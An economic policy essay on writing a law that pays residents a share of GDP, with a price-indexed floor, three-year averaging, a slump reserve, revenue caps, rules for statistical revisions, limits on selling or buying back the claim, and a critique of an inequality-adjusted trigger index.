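| Italy, price increases on larger pensions | Suspended for two years, then partly repaid | Government, then the Constitutional Court | Payers, then some recipients |
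| Sweden, pensions linked to income | Smaller first cut and a tax reduction | Parliament | Recipients |
| Alaska, share of fund earnings | Half vetoed in 2016; annual bargaining since | Governor, legislature and state supreme court | Payers |

Politicians protected recipients when a formula was about to cut a sum of money that people could see. Italy acted within months over a loss of 0.19%. By contrast, British pensions lost nearly two fifths of their value relative to earnings before Parliament restored the link to earnings, and Iranians lost more than half of their payment's buying power and got no protection. A public share of GDP would pay less cash after a recession, so legislators would face pressure to prevent the cut. If they always did so and never recovered the difference, the share would gradually grow, as Britain's pension did.

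Governments mostly overrode the formulas in payers' favour when the cost jumped or the budget was in trouble. This happened in Britain when the earnings figure reached 8.6%, in Alaska during the oil slump and in Italy during its debt crisis, and also when Ukraine and Greece bought back their growth warrants. An AI boom would put a claim to a share of output under the same pressure unless government revenue also grew, as Alaska's did not in 2016.

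Courts helped recipients in Italy but not in Alaska because the two constitutions differ. Italian judges could test the suspension of pension indexation against constitutional rights to an adequate pension. Alaska's constitution bans reserving revenue for particular purposes, so the legislature could not bind its successors. A country with a similar ban would probably have to amend its constitution before a statutory share of output could be binding.

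Of the rules covered here, the US practice of indexing initial Social Security benefits to wages has lasted longest. It may have lasted because it never cuts a benefit that a retiree already receives, and because it raises government spending only gradually, as each new group retires. However, none of these schemes has been through years of very fast growth. Legislators would face far more pressure to change a rule that raised every recipient's payment by 15% in a single year than they have faced under any of these schemes.

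## Writing an entitlement with both a floor and a share

Governments softened pension and dividend formulas when they were about to cut a visible payment, and overrode them when the cost jumped. A law that promises a share of output can prepare for both by guaranteeing a minimum and by spreading increases over several years. In its simplest form, each person receives the larger of two amounts:

Floor = $9,000 × P(t) ÷ P(0)

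Share = 10% × average nominal GDP per person over the latest three years

P(t) is again the consumer price index. If output per person is $90,000, both amounts start at $9,000. The share overtakes the floor as output grows, but the floor still applies if output falls.

The combined rule costs more on average than a floor or a share alone, because recipients always get the larger payment. Suppose next year's output is equally likely to be 10% higher or 10% lower. A plain share pays $9,900 or $8,100, which averages $9,000. Without the three-year average, the floor raises the lower payment to $9,000, which increases the expected cost by 5% to $9,450.

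### A floor under the payment or under its growth

The Canada Health Transfer, the largest federal grant to the provinces, combines a floor and a GDP link in one formula. Under the Government of Canada's *Federal-Provincial Fiscal Arrangements Act* (2024), the total grows each year by 3% or by the three-year average growth of nominal GDP, whichever is larger. The federal government pays it on an equal per-person basis.

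This floor applies to the growth rate, so the transfer keeps every past gain, as British pensions did under the triple lock. If nominal GDP grows 6% a year for a long time and then stays flat for five years, the floor begins to set the transfer's growth rate within two years. Over the last five years of growth and the five flat years, GDP rises 34% and the transfer rises 57%.

A growth floor also gives recipients something to campaign for. In return for better health data, Ottawa guaranteed provinces 5% annual growth in the Canada Health Transfer until March 2028. Forecasters expected GDP growth to beat that floor in only one year, according to parliamentary testimony on openparliament.ca, so the floor would set the increase in most years. The Parliamentary Budget Officer's *Increasing the Canada Health Transfer* (2025) estimated that an election proposal to increase the transfer by GDP growth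 plus 2%, with a 6% floor, would cost C$11.6 billion over five years. The floor is due to return to 3% in 2028–29, when the government expects nominal GDP growth of about 3.8%. The Canadian Federation of Nurses Unions' *Reduced Canada Health Transfer growth rate would see health care funding drop* (2026) presents the lower floor as a cut of billions of dollars.

A floor under the payment itself does not ratchet upwards in this way. After a slump, the claim returns to 10% of output as soon as output recovers.

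### Smoothing

The three-year average spreads a fall in output over three years. If output drops by 10% and stays there, a share without a floor would pay $8,700, then $8,400, then $8,100, which gives a family time to adjust. But the average lags behind growth. At 2% growth, recipients get about 2% less than 10% of current output. At 15% growth they get 12.5% less, and at 30% they get 21% less. A longer average would make payments steadier but would delay recipients' gains during a boom, which is when the share is meant to help them.

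### A reserve for slumps

The lag in the averaging formula can help pay for the floor. Suppose the budget sets aside 10% of each year's GDP, whatever the formula pays out. While the economy grows, the payment is smaller than that, and the difference goes into a reserve. When the payment is larger, because the floor applies or because the average lags behind a fall in GDP, the reserve covers the difference.

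The size of the reserve depends on the depth and length of the slump it should cover. *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870* (Barro and Ursúa 2008) counts 152 falls in GDP per person of 10% or more in 36 countries. Its estimates imply a 3.5% chance of such a crisis each year, with an average fall of 21% to 22% over three and a half years. The sample includes two world wars, so a rich country at peace should probably expect fewer crises. But the paper also reports that American GDP per person fell 29% between 1929 and 1933.

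Suppose output per person falls by 22% over three years and takes three more to recover.

| Year | Output per person | 10% of output | Paid by the reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $82,800 | $8,280 | $720 |
| 2 | $76,500 | $7,650 | $1,350 |
| 3 | $70,200 | $7,020 | $1,980 |
| 4 | $76,500 | $7,650 | $1,350 |
| 5 | $82,800 | $8,280 | $720 |
| 6 | $90,000 | $9,000 | nothing |

The reserve pays $6,120 per person in total, about two thirds of one year's payment. In a country of 340 million people, that is $2.1 trillion.

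Recoveries are often much slower than this. *Recovery from economic disasters* finds that the average loss of output is still above 20% two decades later. If output drops a fifth below its path and then grows at its old rate of 2%, it takes more than eleven years to regain its old level, and the reserve would have to pay about $11,400 per person over that time. A reserve of one year's payment, $9,000 per person or 10% of GDP, would cover the average slump but not a slump this long.

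The lag alone would fill the reserve too slowly. At 2% growth it would bring in less than $200 per person a year at first and take more than 25 years to collect $6,120. At 15% growth it would take five years. The reserve matters most in the early years, because after 13 years of 2% growth a 22% slump would no longer push the share below the floor, so the government would have to put money in at the start. It could put in less if it set the floor at $7,200, a fifth below the opening payment. The same slump would then take $1,770 per person out of the reserve in its first three years, when averaging would keep payments above 10% of output, and most of that money would return during the recovery. But recipients would bear most of the loss, with the payment falling as low as $7,440.

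Governments also find it hard to keep a reserve intact. US states keep funds for unemployment benefits and have long been advised to hold enough to pay a year of benefits at an average recession level. At the start of 2026, only 18 of 53 funds held that much, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. States whose funds run out borrow from the federal government, and employers pay higher federal taxes if their state repays too late.

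A reserve can shrink without a slump, as Alaska's did. The state can spend only from the Permanent Fund's earnings reserve, and between 2020 and 2023 nearly $13 billion moved out of it, mostly in irregular transfers to the fund's protected principal. Rietveld (2024), in *A Rules-Based Permanent-Endowment Model for Alaska*, reports that the reserve then covered 2.9 years of payouts. In simulations, it had a 20% chance of running out within ten years, compared with under 5% in 2021, when it held twice as much. It also fell short in seven of eleven replayed stretches of market history since 1900. A reserve that only tops up a floor can be much smaller than Alaska's, which pays out every year, but any reserve needs a rule that limits withdrawals to its purpose.

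Once the reserve is empty, taxpayers cover the floor, either immediately or later, through borrowing. In the third year of the slump in the table, taxes at 30% of output bring in $21,060 per person, and 43% of that goes to the floor instead of the usual third. The law could make recipients repay the difference from later increases, as Italy's decree on pension accounts originally did. With repayment, the floor would have cost the Italian state at most €2.2 million in any year, according to a briefing from the Camera dei deputati, the lower house of parliament. Parliament then waived the repayment, so a government should not count on getting the money back.

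### A cap and a rising percentage

Fast growth can also strain the budget if the tax system does not reach the people who gain. After ten years of 15% growth, output per person is $364,000 and the combined rule pays about $31,900. If taxes take 30% of all output, that payment uses 29% of revenue. If taxes still take 30% of the original output but only 15% of the extra, the rate Dynan and colleagues estimate for income going entirely to rich owners of capital, the payment uses 47%.

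Capping the payment's annual growth would undo the share when output grows quickly, which is the case the share was meant for. With growth limited to 10% a year, the payment would reach only $23,300 after the same decade, or 6.4% of output. A cap of 40% of tax revenue works better. It would not limit the payment if taxes kept up with output, and at the lower tax rate it would hold the payment to about $27,200. It would also give recipients a direct interest in tax collection, which Ray wanted and a plain share of GDP does not provide. However, a legislature could reduce the claim by cutting taxes. The law would also have to state that the floor overrides the cap, because the floor takes more than 40% of revenue in the slump described above.

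Some countries may want to start with a percentage they can afford and raise it as they grow richer. Raising the whole share from 10% to 15% at a threshold would give people a reason to dispute that threshold, so brackets are safer. The rule might pay 10% of average output per person up to $180,000 and 15% of anything above that. After the decade of 15% growth, it would pay $38,800 instead of the $31,900 from a flat 10%. But if taxes collect 15% of extra output, the higher bracket would use all the new revenue. The $180,000 limit would also have to rise with prices, so the payment would again depend on how statisticians measure AI's falling costs.

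### Six tests

The table leaves out the cap and the higher bracket. It assumes that output per person had been $90,000 for three years, that prices change only in the fourth case, and that statisticians publish each year's figures without delay.

| Case | Floor alone | Share alone | Floor and share | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% growth, after ten years | $9,000 | $10,970 | $10,760 | The floor alone slips to 8% of output |
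| Output falls 10%, same year | $9,000 | $8,100 | $9,000 | The share alone cuts incomes in a recession |
| 15% growth, after ten years | $9,000 | $36,410 | $31,870 | The floor alone slips to 2.5% of output |
| Quantities grow 15% a year and nominal GDP stays flat, after ten years | $2,225 | $9,000 | $9,000 | The floor alone follows prices down |
| A fifth of output booked abroad, after three years | $9,000 | $7,200 | $9,000 | The share alone loses a fifth |
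| A statistical change adds a fifth to GDP, after three years | $9,000 | $10,800 | $10,800 | Both designs with a share overcharge taxpayers |

The combined rule passes the first four tests, but it does worse in a harsher version of the fourth. If people spend less on services that AI has made cheap, nominal GDP and the price index can fall together, shrinking both parts of the rule. A pensioner who spends mostly on rent and personal care would lose badly. A law could prevent the floor from falling in money terms, but this can become expensive. If nominal GDP per person fell to 52% of its old level, as in one version of the haircut economy, a $9,000 floor would take 19% of output.

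The combined rule passes the fifth test only because output has not yet grown. If output per person had first doubled to $180,000 and companies then booked a fifth of it abroad, the share would pay $14,400 instead of $18,000, and a $9,000 floor would not help. The rule fails the sixth test because taxpayers owe $1,800 more per person for the same output, and no floor or average corrects that. To handle both cases, the entitlement needs terms that specify what to do when the statistic changes.

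### The remaining terms

| Question | Draft term |
|---|---|
| Which figure counts? | The nominal GDP of the three latest years, as the statistical office has published it by 1 October. Later revisions affect future payments but not past ones. |
| What if the office changes its methods? | The office publishes the old and new series side by side for three years. The percentage then changes so that both series would have paid the same on average. |
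| What if the figures are late? | The payment uses the last published figure plus 10%, or plus an outside forecast of growth if that is higher. |
| What if GDP stops tracking taxable income? | If the ratio between them moves by more than a tenth for three years, an independent panel proposes a substitute base. The new percentage must match what the old one paid before the ratio moved. |
| Who calculates? | The public audit office, which publishes its working. The finance ministry only pays. |
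| Who counts as a recipient? | Everyone who has lived legally in the country for a year, including children. Output per person uses the same count. |

Ordinary GDP revisions are small enough to ignore. In ICMA's design note, Mark Joy compared early estimates of five-year nominal growth with the settled figures. The early estimates were too low by an average of 1.1 percentage points in Britain and too high by 0.6 in the United States. Either error would change a $9,000 payment by less than $100. Changes of method can have much larger effects. When Nigeria updated its base year in 2014 after 23 years, measured GDP rose by 89%, which would have raised a $9,000 payment to about $17,000.

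The draft term deals with disputes like Argentina's through one adjustment, averaged over three years. In the sixth test, the adjustment cuts the percentage to 8.33% and returns the payment to $9,000. Recipients could object that the newly counted output always existed and that they were owed a tenth of it. The objection is fair, but counting a market trader's sales in national output does not bring in tax on them.

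British inflation-linked bonds show how protection against changes to a price index can weaken. The oldest ones let holders demand early repayment if the Bank of England judged that a change to the index seriously harmed them. Bonds first issued between 2002 and 2005 instead let the finance minister choose a substitute index after consulting an independent body, and later ones offer a substitute only if the index is no longer published. Investors accepted these weaker terms, but citizens cannot sell their claim, so they need something closer to the oldest version, in which somebody other than the finance minister judges the change.

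The penalty for late figures comes from ICMA's London Term Sheet, which raises the last published quarter's GDP by 10%. That is severe for a quarterly figure in ordinary times. But with annual figures and 15% growth, a government would still save money by withholding them, so the draft adds a forecast.

Taxable income in the fourth term means roughly what residents earn plus the tax foreign companies pay. Ireland, where modified GNI is 55% of GDP, would have needed this clause to protect taxpayers. In the fifth test, the clause could protect recipients if residents own the companies and the tax authority can tax their foreign profits, because income is still $90,000 per person and a substitute base would restore the share. If foreigners own the companies, the country has become poorer and the share should fall.

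Canada's law requires the finance minister to calculate and set the growth rate at least three months before the fiscal year begins. One of the three years in the average has not happened by then, so the government that makes the payments also forecasts part of the growth that determines their size. For a claim that cost a tenth of GDP, lowering one year's forecast by a percentage point would save about 0.03% of GDP.

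The rule on recipients also affects how people see newcomers. While the share applies, the total cost is 10% of GDP however many people divide it. A newcomer who produces the average amount changes nobody's payment, but if the population rises by 1% and output does not rise, everyone loses about $90 a year. When the floor applies, each newcomer instead costs taxpayers another $9,000. A longer waiting period would reduce both effects but leave some taxpaying residents without a claim.

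### Selling the claim or borrowing against it

In some circumstances, a claim is worth more to people if they can sell it. A lump sum would help more than a monthly payment if someone wanted to retrain, start a business or move away from a town that has lost its main employer. Someone with a short life expectancy might also prefer the money now. Sales would also create a market price, which would fall if investors distrusted the statistics.

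A household that sold its entitlement might get a low price. Suppose the payment starts at $9,000 next year and grows 2% a year for forty years. It would be worth about $243,000 to an investor who wants a 4% return. But buyers would fear that a later legislature might cut the payment. If they demanded the extra 6.65 percentage points that Igan and colleagues measured for Ukraine's warrants, they would pay about $100,000. People short of cash would be the most likely to accept.

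People who sold their claims and later ran out of money would still need public support, so taxpayers could pay for the same person twice. A legislature would also hesitate much less to cut payments owned by a few investment funds than payments going to forty million voters. These reasons seem strong enough to forbid sales, even though the ban will hurt some people who had a sensible plan for the money.

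Whether to allow borrowing against the payment is harder to decide. A recipient with a guaranteed income could borrow far more cheaply than from a payday lender, and could repay out of future payments without giving up the claim. But a lender who can collect directly from the payment has little reason to check whether the loan is wise, and deductions can push a household below the floor. Italy lets retirees assign part of their state pension to a lender by contract, up to a fifth of the pension. Under a similar limit, a public lender could advance one year's payment of $9,000 and recover up to $1,800 a year, so repayment would take at least five years before interest.

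### Whether the state may buy the claim back

A buyback clause lets a government end a promise it can no longer afford without breaking it. Ukraine and Greece both used one for their GDP-linked warrants, and holders of Ukraine's warrants did well in the exchange. Without such a clause, a government under pressure might repeal the claim and pay nothing.

But the government also chooses when to buy, and it knows more than recipients about its own budget and statistics. It gains most by buying just before a boom. The London Term Sheet gives the issuer no right to repay its bonds early, and a citizen is in a much weaker position than a bondholder to refuse an offer.

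A fair price would also be very hard to pay. At $243,000, each claim is worth 2.7 years of output per person, so to buy them all the government would have to issue ordinary debt worth 270% of GDP and tax the same citizens to pay the interest. A universal buyback therefore saves money only if the price is too low. It would be safer to ban buyouts of individuals and set a fixed procedure for ending the whole scheme, such as two votes with an election between them and several years of continued payments. The procedure would need to be in the constitution, because a later legislature could repeal an ordinary statute.

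### A trigger that counts inequality

None of these rules depends on how evenly a country shares its income. A legislature might therefore raise the percentage when inequality rises instead of when output does. *GAGI* (Kandasamy, 2026) proposes an index that could trigger the increase. The index multiplies GDP per person by one minus the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has all the income). It then divides by consumer prices and compares the result with 2010.

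The Gini term captures changes in inequality, which GDP alone does not measure. If output per person rises by 10% while the Gini coefficient rises from 0.41 to 0.47, the adjusted figure falls by about 1%, because 1.10 × 0.53 ÷ 0.59 = 0.99. A law could respond to such a fall by raising the share from 10% to 12%.

The published formula is seriously flawed because it removes inflation twice. It starts from GDP at constant prices, which already excludes inflation, and then divides by the consumer price index. With no growth, no change in inequality and 2% inflation, the index drops below 0.85 in the ninth year even though nobody has become poorer. Kandasamy uses 0.85 to illustrate a danger level and calls it "purely indicative". The paper defends the second adjustment because consumer prices and the prices of domestic output can diverge. That would justify correcting for the difference between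 the two price indexes, but not removing all inflation a second time.

In the paper's American figures, consumer prices rose 24.6% between January 2019 and March 2026, which by itself lowers the index by 20%. The rise in the Gini coefficient from 0.400 to 0.418 since 2010 lowers it by 3%. Most of the apparent fall in welfare relative to GDP therefore comes from the extra division by consumer prices. Kandasamy expected this effect to be minor but had not yet run the comparison that would test this. Using nominal GDP per person divided by consumer prices would fix the problem.

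Even a corrected index would be easier to dispute than GDP, because Gini figures are published late and countries calculate them differently. An error of 0.01 in the Gini, from 0.41 to 0.42, changes the index by 1.7%. Near a threshold, that could decide whether every resident receives another $1,800 a year.

The claim would also change the index that triggers it. If a flat 10% tax on income funds equal payments to everyone, a Gini coefficient of 0.47 falls to 0.42. A trigger based on income after taxes and transfers might then turn off, while one based on income before them would not reflect whether the policy had worked. A legislature could avoid both problems by using the index only to require a public review and a vote on the percentage.
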